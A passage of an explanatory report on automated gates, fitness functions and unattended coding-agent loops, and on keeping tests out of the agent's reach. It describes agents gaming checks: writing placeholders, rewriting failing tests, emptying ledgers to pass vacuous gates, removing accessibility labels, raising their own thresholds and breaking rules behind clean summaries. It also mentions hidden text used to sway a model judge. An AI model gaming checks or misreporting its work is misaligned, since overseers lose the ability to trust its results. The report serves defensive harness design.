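# Fitness functions and gates that coding agents cannot edit: the case for and against unattended agent loops

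## What fitness functions, gates and unattended agent loops are

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges a task done. Traditionally, a programmer reads every change to a product's code before it goes in. Some teams now skip this step for code that agents write. They run the agent in a loop, sometimes overnight, and accept whatever passes a set of automated checks. How well this works depends a good deal on the checks and on whether the agent can change them.

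### One change, from request to release

Programmers keep a product's code in a repository, which stores the current files and every earlier version of them. The repository has a main branch, which is the official copy, and side branches where people or agents can work without changing it. When someone asks a coding agent for a change, the agent reads the relevant files, edits them on a side branch and runs the tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. If a test fails, the agent edits the code again.

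Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which CIOL's *Anthropic's Claude Ship Takes On The Work* explains as a proposal to add or modify code in a shared project. The pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), in which a server runs the tests again, usually along with other checks such as a scan for security holes. This second run is useful because it does not rely on the agent's own report that the tests passed. The repository's branch protection rules set what must pass before anyone can merge the change into the main branch. After the merge, a release delivers the new version to users.

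A gate is a check that stops a merge or a release when it fails, rather than only printing a warning.

Anthropic described a real case in November 2026, when it launched a set of agents called Claude Ship. A customer had misread documentation, which implied that an administrator's key could retrieve usage data for two subscription plans. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), a product manager asked Claude Tag, an Anthropic AI tool, whether a fix was under way, and Claude Tag opened a pull request with the correction. A reviewing agent found no blocking issues, and a "documentation reviewer" signed off (the article does not specify whether this was a person). The change then passed Claude Approvals, which checks each change against a policy the team has written in a repository file. The correction went into the main branch that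 evening.

That last step is automatic approval, in which software grants permission to merge under a written policy and no human reads the change. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that if the team also turns on auto-merge at GitHub, the service that hosts the repository, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it. A wrong sentence in the documentation is easy to correct, but a change to the billing code can be merged the same way if the policy allows it.

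### Fitness functions, oracles and the harness

A program can pass every ordinary test and still get slower each month, or become so tangled that nobody can safely change it. Fitness functions are meant to detect this kind of decay. Neal Ford, Rebecca Parsons and Patrick Kua took the term from evolutionary computing, where a design emerges through many small variations and engineers use a score to tell which are better. For an aircraft wing, the score might combine wind resistance and weight. *Chapter 2. Fitness Functions*, from their O'Reilly book *Building Evolutionary Architectures*, defines the software version as "an objective integrity assessment of some architectural characteristic(s)".

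In practice, a fitness function is usually an automated test of whether a system still has a property that its designers chose. One might fail if code that draws the screen calls the database directly, and another if a page takes longer than a fixed time to load. The book's second edition compares a fitness function to a unit test (a test of one small piece of code), except that it checks the architecture. The term describes what a check is for more than how it works, and the consultancy Thoughtworks says existing unit tests, metrics and monitors can all serve as fitness functions. Not every fitness function is a gate. A chart of loading times on the office wall is a fitness function of a sort, but it becomes a gate only if someone makes merging code depend on those times.

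An oracle is any independent source of the right answer. Suppose a team wants an agent to rewrite a payroll program in a newer language. The old program is an oracle because the team can run both versions on the same ten thousand payslips and compare the results. Independence matters because if an agent misreads the request and writes both the code and its tests, the code will probably pass tests that rest on the same misreading.

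All of these belong to the harness, meaning everything around the model that steers it: instructions, tools, permissions and checks. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) describes the harness as the walls around a loop, including the sandbox (a closed-off machine where the agent can do limited damage), the memory kept between runs, and the gates that determine what counts as done. He calls many harnessed loops drawing on one queue of work a software factory.

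### From Ralph to the goal commands

An agent loop is a program that keeps giving a coding agent work, or the same goal again, without a person prompting each step. The best-known early one is a single line of shell script, published by the developer Geoffrey Huntley in a post that Future AGI, a software vendor, dates to 14 July 2025:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line passes a file of instructions to the agent, waits for the agent to stop, and repeats this forever. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley named the technique after the dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*. He was using it to build a new programming language called CURSED.

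Each pass starts with an empty context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, so anything the agent needs from earlier passes has to be saved in files. Huntley keeps the specifications in a folder and a to-do list in a file. On each pass the agent reads both, picks the item that seems most important, checks whether the code already has that feature, writes the feature if it doesn't, and runs the tests for that piece. If they pass, it updates the list and records the change in the repository. Huntley insists on one item per pass because, in his experience, results get worse as the window fills.

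A loop needs something to reject bad code, which Huntley calls backpressure. Tests, type checkers (programs that catch mismatched kinds of data before the code runs) and security scanners can all supply it. Backpressure can also slow the loop. Huntley chose Rust, a language with a strict but slow compiler, accepting fewer turns of the loop in exchange for more correctness.

Ralph's checks are soft in that the agent writes many of them and may remove them. Huntley has the agent note beside each test why it exists, so that a later pass can decide whether to keep, change or delete it. He also complains that the agent tends to write placeholders, which compile but don't do the job, and he blames training that rewards code for compiling. To counter this, he adds an instruction in capital letters and runs more loops to find placeholders. Some mornings he wakes to a codebase that does not compile,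 and has to choose between discarding the night's work and writing new prompts to rescue it.

Huntley also supervised the agent. He describes watching its output for bad habits and often throwing out the to-do list. Even so, it took him a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword twice, for conflicting purposes. Tests based on that specification could hardly have caught the mistake.

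The companies that sell coding agents soon built the loop into their products. Anthropic released an official Ralph plugin in December 2025, according to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*. OpenAI added a `/goal` command to its agent Codex on 30 April 2026, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*. On 21 May, OpenAI removed the command's "experimental" label and announced that Codex would keep working towards a goal "even across hours or days", in a statement reproduced by gihyo.jp (2026). Anthropic added a `/goal` command to Claude Code the same month, according to PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026).

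Ralph never stops by itself, whereas a goal command needs a way to determine when the work is finished. The two products handle this differently. In Codex, the model doing the work marks the goal complete, and it is instructed to compare the objective with concrete evidence first. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* suggests goals such as bringing the checkout's p95 latency (the waiting time that 95% of requests stay within) below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests still pass. Such a goal is effectively a fitness function combined with a test suite. The user can also set a budget. If it runs out, the work stops but does not count as a success.

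After each turn, Claude Code sends the goal and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model, which judges whether the goal is met, not yet met, or impossible. This evaluator doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the working agent has put into the conversation. Anthropic's documentation advises users to write constraints into the goal, for instance that no other test file may change. The agent still has permission to edit the test files, however, and the evaluator can detect an edit only if the conversation shows it. A team that wants firmer enforcement can use a Stop hook, which can run a fixed script after every turn.

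An agent can work for ten hours without a prompt and still end with a pull request that a person reads line by line. Osmani describes a nightly job by Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, in which an agent fixes one bad coding habit and opens one pull request, short enough for the team to read in the morning. Nobody watches this loop run, and Osmani calls it unattended. This report uses a stricter definition, in which a loop is unattended only if its changes are merged without a person reading each one.

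### Degrees of supervision

In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Kief Morris (2026), a technologist at Thoughtworks, distinguishes two loops. In the "why loop", people turn an idea into working software, look at the result and revise the idea. The "how loop" is the work of building the software, with its code, tests and designs. Morris assumes that people stay in charge of the why loop and asks where they should stand in relation to the how loop.

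People can stay outside the agent's loop, stating what they want and leaving the rest to the agent. They can also work in the loop and inspect each line, but this holds everything up because agents write faster than people read. Morris prefers a position he calls "on the loop", where people build and maintain the harness. For example, if the agent puts a database call where none belongs, a person in the loop corrects that line or tells the agent to, while a person on the loop adds a rule to the harness so that the next such call fails a check.

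Morris would go further and have agents recommend improvements to the harness, with automatic approval for those that score well enough on risk, cost and benefit. This is hard to reconcile with checks that the agent cannot edit, and he does not say which parts of the harness should be off limits. He concedes that for routine work the result might look much like having people outside the loop.

Dan Shapiro's scale, modelled on the levels of driving automation, is finer. Willison's *The Five Levels* (2026) lists its six levels, numbered from zero to five. Phoenix's *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence* adds some detail on the upper ones.

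| Level | Shapiro's label | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Takes suggestions or copies snippets from a chatbot |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews all of them |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works in tandem with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Leaves most of the writing to the model and reviews full time |
| 4 | Engineering team | Writes specifications, goes away for 12 hours, checks whether the tests pass |
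| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications; nobody reads the code |

The "dark" in level 5 refers to robot factories that run with the lights off. Willison had seen one team work this way, StrongDM's AI group, where nobody looks at the agents' code. Supervision changes most between levels 3 and 4, when people start relying on passing tests instead of reading the code.

Shapiro's levels describe a whole way of working, but a team can use different levels for different work. Osmani would decide loop by loop, and keep human review wherever a mistake would be serious and only a person could catch it. With a policy file like the one in Claude Ship, a team can make that decision for each change.

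Approving an agent's actions is different from reviewing its code. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, and a user who approves each request may feel closely involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude puts to them but only 3% of single permission requests. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, but a person can approve every command without having read the resulting code.

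### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. AI companies are probably not typical, and they have an interest in reporting large numbers. The analytics firm DX asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written in the first quarter of 2026, and the average answer was about 30%. Both figures are self-reported, and DX's rests on developers' impressions.

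Weekly pull requests on public GitHub that carry Claude Code's marker also rose, from 7,700 in September 2025 to 514,000 in August 2026 (Amplifying, 2026). This count misses private repositories and changes that lose the marker when they are merged.

The number of human reviewers has not grown to match, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds across 718 firms that review has become a bottleneck where agents are in use. This makes it appealing to let automated checks do the reviewing. A person who reads a change may notice almost anything, including that the request itself was a mistake, as with Huntley's doubled keyword. A check catches only what somebody thought to write down, but it does so on every change and at any hour, provided the agent cannot weaken it. The question is when checks that the agent cannot edit can replace a person reading the change.

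## How fitness functions are written and maintained

A team has to turn an opinion about good software into something a computer can measure before an automated check can do part of a reviewer's job. Architects faced this problem before coding agents existed. Ford, Parsons and colleagues (2022) write in *Chapter 4. Automating Architectural Governance* that architects used to have little besides manual code reviews and review boards to enforce their decisions, and they propose fitness functions to automate that enforcement. Writing a fitness function involves a handful of decisions, most of which the team makes before writing any code.

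### From a property to a gate

A team starts by naming the property it wants to protect. Continuous Architecture's *Fitness Functions*, a guide for architects, recommends starting with three properties and stopping at five or six. The choice can be personal. According to the guide, Neal Ford counted the gendered pronouns in his book as he wrote it. Forestwalk's *Test Coverage Won't Save You* describes a more typical check at a software company, which stops the code behind an AI agent's tools from calling an AI model again, because nested calls could freeze a live meeting. *Fitness Functions* advises the whole team to review its measures every week, so a limit of six makes sense for them. A team can probably run more gates than that, since a gate needs attention only when it fails.

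The next step is to choose a measure. Many properties can't be measured directly, so teams use a proxy. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, built 69 small agent loops for tasks in law, finance, medicine and software, each with its own gate. Their gate for readable prose requires an average of at most 25 words per sentence, which they admit is only a proxy. Their gate for a complete runbook (the operating instructions for a system) checks for seven headings. An early version passed a runbook with all seven headings but no text under them, so the gate now also requires text under the headings.

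The measure needs a threshold. Continuous Architecture asks for today's value, a target, and the value at which the check fails. Starting from a measured value is important because an invented one can be badly wrong for a long time before anyone notices. In 65 of their 69 loops, Bhardwaj and colleagues had set a limit of 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts. When they timed real agents, the median for a single attempt was 48 seconds. They hadn't noticed the mistake earlier because the harness checked the time limit only between attempts, and the demonstration worker in their tests finished in under half a second. They now allow 90 seconds per attempt.

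The team also chooses when the check runs. Birgitta Böckeler of Thoughtworks, in *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), would decide this by cost, speed and importance. Type checkers and quick tests can run while the agent is working, before it commits the change to the repository. Slower checks can wait until the change has joined the main branch. A search for dead code or outdated libraries can run on a schedule, since those problems build up gradually. Böckeler also repeats the quick checks in continuous integration, where they run on a clean machine.

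Finally, a failed fitness function has to trigger a response. *The Up-and-Running Guide to Architectural Fitness Functions* (2023) lists a failed test run, a blocked deployment and an alert to the team as possible effects, and distinguishes fitness functions from ordinary monitoring partly by these effects. In an unattended loop, an alert is a weak response because the change may be live before anyone reads it. Blocking the merge is safer, although each false alarm then holds up an acceptable change.

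### The types of fitness function

*Building Evolutionary Architectures* (Ford, Parsons and colleagues, 2022) classifies fitness functions in several ways, and one function can belong to several types. Most of the examples below come from Will Larson's *Notes on Building Evolutionary Architectures*.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Tests one property in one context | A type checker that runs over a codebase |
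| Holistic | Tests several properties together in a shared context | A check that no personal data reaches the logs |
| Triggered | Runs when a particular event happens | A test that starts with every pull request |
| Continual | Runs all the time | An alert on slow responses or rising server costs |
| Static | Applies a fixed standard | A unit test that either passes or fails |
| Dynamic | Applies a standard that shifts with circumstances | A limit on the age of stored data that loosens when traffic is heavy |
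| Automated | Needs no person to run it | Any of the tests above that run in continuous integration |
| Manual | Needs a person to carry it out | A review of a legal requirement |

Automated, triggered functions with a fixed standard are the easiest to use as gates because they clearly pass or fail each change before it merges. Holistic functions are harder to write but can reveal trade-offs. For instance, storing more data in memory might make pages load faster but show customers old prices.

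### Three checks on a billing system

Suppose an online shop (an invented one) lets agents change its billing code. The team wants three things. Billing may not import code from the web pages, so that a redesign of the site can't break the invoices. 95% of requests must finish within 200 milliseconds. And the number of overly complex functions must not rise. In Python, the checks might look like this:

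```python
def test_billing_does_not_import_web():
    files = list(Path("billing").rglob("*.py"))
    assert files, "No billing files found. Has the folder moved?"
    bad = [str(f) for f in files if "web" in imported_packages(f)]
    assert not bad, f"Billing must not import web code: {bad}"
```

def test_95_percent_of_requests_within_200_ms():
    times = replay_recorded_requests()    # milliseconds per request
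    assert len(times) >= 1000
    slow = sum(t > 200 for t in times)
    assert slow <= 0.05 * len(times), f"{slow} slow requests"

def test_complex_functions_do_not_increase():
    scores = complexity_of_every_function()
    assert scores, "No functions found"
    count = sum(s > 10 for s in scores)
    ceiling = read_ceiling()              # 38 at the start
    assert count <= ceiling, f"{count} complex functions, ceiling {ceiling}"
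```

Each `assert` line makes the test fail if its condition is false. The helper functions, which the team would write separately, collect the imports, times and scores. With 1,000 recorded requests, the speed check passes with 50 slow ones and fails with 51. The server should do the timing, because if the check read the times from a file the agent wrote, the agent could pass with invented numbers. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this fault self-attestation.

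The last test is a ratchet, a threshold that may only tighten. It limits the number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate routes through a function, so every extra "if" or loop raises the score. When the team introduces the check, 38 functions score above 10. A limit of 38 leaves those functions alone and blocks any change that increases their number, whereas a limit of zero would block every change until someone had rewritten all 38.

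An agent now adds refunds, and its change brings the count to 41, so the gate blocks the merge. The agent simplifies its three new functions, the count returns to 38, and the change merges. A few weeks later, a clean-up brings the count down to 35. After that merge, a script sets the ceiling to the smaller of the old ceiling and the new count, which is 35. A later change that brings the count to 36 will fail, though it would have passed before the clean-up. This works only if the agent doesn't have permission to edit the script or the stored number.

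This ratchet counts only how many functions are above the limit, not how far above it they are, so a function's complexity can rise from 12 to 60 without changing the count. An agent can also add a complex function if it simplifies another. A team worried about this could store a ceiling for each function.

The lines that require at least some files, requests or functions guard against a common fault, which is a gate that passes when there is nothing to check. In one of the loops in *Bounded Loops*, an agent has to repair a set of accounts. The gate tested that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a gate vacuous, and their remedy is to test that the thing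 exists before testing anything else about it.

### Error messages that help the agent

An agent told only that 41 exceeds the limit of 38 may find a bad way to reduce the number. A good error message explains the rule and suggests a repair. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Böckeler describes using such messages on a dashboard she had rebuilt with AI. One rule forbids code that connects to outside services from importing the layer above it. The error message names the rule and summarizes how all the layers are arranged. Agents broke her dependency rules a handful of times and corrected themselves after seeing the errors. This is one developer's experience with one application, but the technique takes little effort to try. OpenAI also enforces layers on one of its projects, using custom linters, which are programs that scan code for forbidden patterns.

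Forestwalk found that the message also has to rule out fixes that harm qualities the metric doesn't measure. Its ratchet on the amount of JavaScript its web page loads starts at the current size and fails if a change adds more than 5 KiB. Early on, agents sometimes shrank the code by removing labels that screen readers need or helpful text on empty screens. The message now begins with an instruction to find out whether the growth was accidental. It then lists repairs that keep quality intact, such as removing duplicated code, followed by things the agent must not sacrifice. Forestwalk's example message, for code that has grown from 700 to 729 KiB, also includes a procedure for intentional growth.

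For the billing ratchet, a message in this style might read:

```text
41 complex functions; the ceiling is 38.
New: issue_refund, split_invoice, apply_credit.
Try separating the calculations from the database calls.
Do not remove error handling or drop part of the requested feature.
```

Böckeler gives her agent more freedom than a ratchet would. The agent may suppress a warning if it gives a reason, and it may raise some thresholds slightly if it decides rewriting the code isn't worthwhile. It often raised the complexity threshold, and she later found that this was the only rule she had written no guidance for. When she pushed back, the agent suggested good simplifications. She starts her code reviews with these exceptions, which makes the arrangement fairly safe. In an unattended loop, nobody would review them, and the thresholds could rise with every change.

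### Guides, sensors and the problem of behaviour

Böckeler divides a harness into guides, such as a file of coding conventions, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, such as a test suite, which check what it has done. In these terms, a gate is a sensor that can stop a change. An agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes, but without sensors nobody finds out whether the guides worked.

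She also separates "computational" controls, which run as fixed code, from "inferential" ones, which rely on a language model. Fixed-code checks usually take milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results. Model-based checks are slower, cost more and may give different answers on different runs, but they can deal with meaning. For example, a linter can spot two identical functions, but it takes a model or a person to spot two differently written functions that do the same job.

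Böckeler compared these controls with the mistakes she had seen agents make. Checks written as fixed code were good at catching structural faults such as duplicated code, missing test coverage and broken layering. Checks that used models helped somewhat with redundant tests and overcomplicated solutions. Neither kind reliably caught some of the more serious mistakes, such as misdiagnosing a bug or misunderstanding the request.

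This is largely why Böckeler considers behaviour harder to check than structure. A structural rule such as "billing may not import web code" applies to every change, and tools for enforcing it have existed for years. Checking behaviour requires a new statement of the correct result for each feature, and no sensor can check whether the agent delivered what was wanted if nobody has specified it. Teams that give agents a lot of freedom typically write a specification, let the agent write the tests, and check that the tests pass. Böckeler thinks this relies too heavily on AI-written tests. Some of her colleagues get good results from approved fixtures, where, roughly, a person approves stored examples of correct output and the tests compare new output with them. She says these suit some areas better than others.

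### When a model may give the verdict

Some architectural questions can't be settled by a fixed rule but aren't just matters of taste. A program can detect that the checkout service has started using data from the payment service, but it can't easily tell whether the new dependency is reasonable or the start of excessive coupling. InfoQ's *Agentic Fitness Functions*, by participants in a course for architects, proposes letting a model judge such cases if it is given limited evidence and explicit criteria. The model receives the change, the relevant design decisions and a written rubric, and returns a score, its confidence and its reasons. Fixed code still handles anything that a rule or threshold can settle.

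The InfoQ article proposes that every model-based check start as advice. Before giving a check any influence, it proposes testing it on 20 to 50 past changes that architects have already classed as acceptable, risky or unacceptable, and repeating the test whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes. A person decides if the model's result is uncertain, if two judges disagree, or if a mistake could do widespread damage. The article also proposes turning recurring findings into fixed rules. This seems sensible, though the article reports no error rates for its small reference program. The policy also means that the hardest changes would not go through unattended.

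Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that a change should pass only if both a fixed-code gate and a model accept it. A faulty change still has to get past the fixed-code gate, so the model cannot increase the number of faulty changes accepted, even if its judgement is poor or someone hides text in the code to get the model to approve it. If approval from either one were enough, the model could let through changes that the fixed-code gate had rejected. Requiring both does mean that the model may reject good work.

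### Looking after the checks

Continuous Architecture recommends giving every fitness function an owner, who makes sure that someone measures it regularly. The team reviews the results each week and agrees on a plan for anything failing. Larson's notes on the book mention a review of the whole set at least once a year, which he thinks is quite infrequent. A year looks especially long for agents, which can change a great deal of code in a month. An owner is also useful when a check and a request conflict, because somebody other than the agent should decide which takes priority.

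Sometimes a change should be allowed to break the rule. A new feature may need more JavaScript, or an unavoidable piece of tax law may need a complex function. Forestwalk asks for an explanation in the pull request when growth is intentional. Böckeler keeps suppressions in the code next to the line they apply to, where a reviewer can see them. Both methods work only if someone reads the explanation. For an unattended loop, it would be safer to hold the change until the owner grants an exception, and to give the exception an end date so that it doesn't become permanent by accident.

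When a check raises false alarms, people learn to ignore it, but an agent will often rewrite good code to satisfy it. Each time Böckeler turned on a new set of rules, it flagged both irrelevant issues and real problems, and she worried that the agent would restructure code needlessly in response. She saw a mild case of this with two length limits, which led to some useful simplification but also to ever smaller screen components that passed long lists of values to one another.

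People who write checks may be poor at predicting where those checks are too strict. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faults in their gates by hand before building their test apparatus. Four gates accepted bad work, and the documentation for three of them mentioned the weakness. Two gates rejected good work, and the documentation for both omitted the problem. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, but a plausible explanation is that people write checks with bad cases in mind and don't think of the unusual good ones.

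Over time, a threshold can become too strict or too loose. If the shop's database grows, the 200-millisecond limit may become unreachable, and the agent will waste effort trying to meet it. If new servers bring the usual time down to 80 milliseconds, requests can become more than twice as slow before the check fails. Limits that are too loose are easy to miss because nobody complains. The InfoQ article suggests having a model periodically compare old design decisions with current traffic, costs and incidents. The model would alert an architect but wouldn't block any changes.

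Teams should eventually remove some checks. A test can enforce an old pattern long after the team has abandoned it, and agents will keep using that pattern to pass. Forestwalk runs a model-based search for such tests every night. But deleting a test is also the easiest way for an agent to get past it, so a person should decide when to retire one.

Böckeler asks whether a check that never fails means that the code is good or that the check detects nothing. One way to find out is to deliberately break something the check should catch.

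### Testing the gates by mutation

Mutation testing, usually applied to test suites, inserts small faults into code and counts how many the checks catch. Böckeler ran the mutation testing tool Stryker on her dashboard and looked at one file in which her tests ran every statement at least once. The tests still passed after 13 of Stryker's changes to the file. A large acceptance test ran the code without checking its output. Mutation testing takes a lot of computing, so she ran it by hand from time to time rather than after every change.

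Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the idea to gates. They took finished work that a gate had accepted, altered it, and ran the gate again. Of the 209 harmful variants, simple programs made 171 by emptying a file or replacing its contents with filler, and five AI agents wrote the other 38. The agents saw the purpose of each loop and the finished work but not the gate, and they had to defeat the purpose while appearing to meet the requirement. The researchers also used 62 harmless variants to test whether the gates rejected good work. The tests uncovered 47 faults in gates that had already passed review. After repairs, the gates gave no wrong verdicts on the 271 variants.

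No errors in a finite number of trials does not mean an error rate of zero. Suppose the gates wrongly accept a share *p* of harmful variants. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

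With 209 harmful variants, 0.025^(1/209) is about 0.9825, which gives an upper bound of 1.75% on the rate of wrongly accepted work. With 62 harmless variants, the upper bound on the rate of wrongly rejected work is 5.78%. Bhardwaj and colleagues report 1.8% and 5.8%. They use the Wilson interval, a slightly different method whose upper bound for zero errors is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), or 1.80% and 5.83%.

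By the same formula, a model that correctly judged all 20 past changes in an InfoQ calibration set could still have an error rate of almost 17%. With 50 changes, the bound is about 7%. Repeated attempts increase the risk of accepting a faulty change. If a gate has a 1.8% chance of accepting a faulty attempt, and an agent makes ten faulty attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.982^10, or roughly 17%, assuming independent errors.

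Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that even the 1.8% understates how often the gates accept harmful variants, because they had repaired the gates using the same kinds of variants they then tested them on. They therefore froze the gates and tried a new kind of variant, which kept the structure of a document or program but removed the content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 harmful variants, or 23.3% (95% interval 14.4% to 35.4%). One gate passed a data-processing agreement that had all its clause headings but no clauses. The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from a small sample and assumes that future faults will resemble those in the trial, but agents may well produce other kinds. Bhardwaj and colleagues also wrote both the gates and most of the variants, so neither percentage should be applied to another team's checks.

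A gate can also get worse while its own code stays the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A gate becomes stale when its reference data ages and it starts rejecting good work, which people soon notice. It becomes hollow when the code around it changes so that the gate still runs but no longer constrains anything.

The shop's import rule could easily become hollow. Suppose agents start putting new billing code in a folder called `payments` and leave two old files in `billing`. The test still finds files and passes, but it no longer examines the code that matters. Böckeler had a similar problem when her agent created folders outside the planned structure, so she added a rule that every new file must belong to a known folder. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a more general way to detect hollowing, which is to run the same harmful variants against a gate at successive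 points in a project's history and watch for a falling catch rate. They expect hollowing to be the more common form of decay, but they have not yet run the experiment.

### How often the tests themselves are wrong

Some of the best evidence on faulty tests comes from benchmarks, the problem sets AI companies use to compare their models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and tests it cannot see then check the result. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set, which is more care than most companies give their tests.

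OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4%. Because o3 had struggled with all of these problems, faulty tests were bound to be overrepresented. If every other problem were sound, about 16% of the full benchmark would be faulty.

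Most of the faults would make a test reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One of these descriptions covered a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

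OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for detailed review. After agents investigated these tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The other 445 tasks may include more broken ones, since nobody reviewed them in depth. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a developer who separately audited the whole set estimates that 15 to 24% of its tasks are unsolvable.

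These percentages may not apply to a company's own gates. The benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. A team that writes its tests and requests together should be able to avoid some of these mismatches. But the same faults can occur in an agent loop, where an overly strict test may lead the agent to change correct code. Tests that check too little are the greater danger for unattended merging because they let incomplete work through unnoticed. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the investigating agents found it in 4.1%.

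## How checks are kept out of the agent's reach

When a test rejects a correct change, someone has to repair the test, and the agent that failed it is often the first to notice. But letting that agent make the repair is risky, because it could then pass by rewriting the test instead of doing the work. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, describes an agent that rewrote a failing test and called the original wrong. The agent may have been right, but its own claim is not enough to justify the change.

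Accountants handle a similar problem with separation of duties. The clerk who pays the suppliers doesn't also compare the payments with the bank statement, so the owner of the business doesn't have to trust one person not to hide an error or a theft. The same reasoning applies to agents, whatever one thinks about their intentions, because a careless edit to a test produces the same false pass as a deliberate one. Kertos' *Ensure a CODEOWNERS file exists in the repository*, a software vendor's help page, gives segregation of duties as one reason to name owners for the files in a repository.

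The main protections, from weakest to strongest, are a written instruction, a local hook, a read-only file, a rule on the repository server, an evaluator that runs elsewhere under another identity, and a holdout check. Most teams will want several of them, because the weaker ones are easy to set up and give the agent quicker feedback.

### Written instructions

A team can write "do not edit the tests" in the file of instructions that the agent reads when it starts. In *From prompt rules to failing tests*, Gillen set out to show that such rules don't work, but found that current models follow them most of the time. The same instructions failed almost every time with a model of the previous generation, so a team can't assume that a rule will still work after a change of model. The team also might not notice when an agent breaks a rule. Some of Gillen's agents did so, yet passed every functional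 test and wrote a clean summary.

An instruction can also lose its effect during a long session. Thoughtworks' *Designing agentic delivery for bounded context and bounded human attention* gives the example of a project whose one security rule forbids storing login tokens in the browser's localStorage. The agent reads a long security guide, searches the code and reads a failing test log. When it later adds a "remember me" checkbox, it puts the token in localStorage. The rule is still in the context window, but there is so much other text that the rule no longer affects the result. A written instruction therefore makes a breach less likely but can't rule it out.

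### Local hooks

A hook is a script that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's session. GitHub's *Application card* mentions hooks that run before or after a tool call, at the start or end of a session, and after an error. A team could use a hook to block edits to the test folder, and the agent would get that feedback immediately instead of after opening a pull request. Unlike an instruction, a hook works the same way no matter how long the session has lasted.

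A local hook's guarantee covers only the machine it runs on. That is the same machine the agent uses, often under the same user account, so the hook is only as secure as that machine's settings. The repository server can't verify that the hook ran. Hooks are useful for early warnings, but the check that decides whether a change merges should run somewhere else.

Permission prompts work at the same level. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a terminal agent, normally asks its user before it changes a file or runs a command. In October, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available. With this feature, a language model evaluates each request, allows those it classes as clearly safe, and leaves the rest to the user. This spares the user many prompts, but the local protection now depends on a model's judgment, and in an unattended loop nobody is there to answer the remaining requests.

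### Read-only files

The operating system can refuse changes to a file if the agent's account lacks permission to write to it. This guarantees that the file is unchanged at the end of the session, but the team still has to decide which files to protect. *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (Kenny, 2026) sorts files into "free", "propose" and "frozen". The agent can change free files, which are mostly ordinary code. For a propose file, it can collect evidence and suggest a change, but a person decides. The agent can't change frozen files, which determine the score. They include the approved test requests, starting data, existing checks and scoring rules.

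Kenny lets the agent add a check for a failure it has seen, as long as it doesn't weaken an existing one. An extra check can't let through anything the old ones would have stopped, but it can block good work. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Compound Maintainer Gates for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports research from the University of Luxembourg in which 8 to 17% of tests written by language models passed on broken code and failed once someone fixed the bug. Freezing such a test would block the fix. The briefing recommends running each new test on the code as it was before the agent's repair, because a test that also passes there hasn't detected the bug.

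A read-only file on the agent's machine is only a copy. The official version is in the repository, where GitHub can enforce the same restriction. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, administrators can list up to 200 file paths, and the server then rejects any push (an upload of changes) that touches them.

### Rules on the repository server

The server checks the credentials on every request to change the main branch and refuses the request if they lack permission. This rule applies regardless of what happens on the agent's machine.

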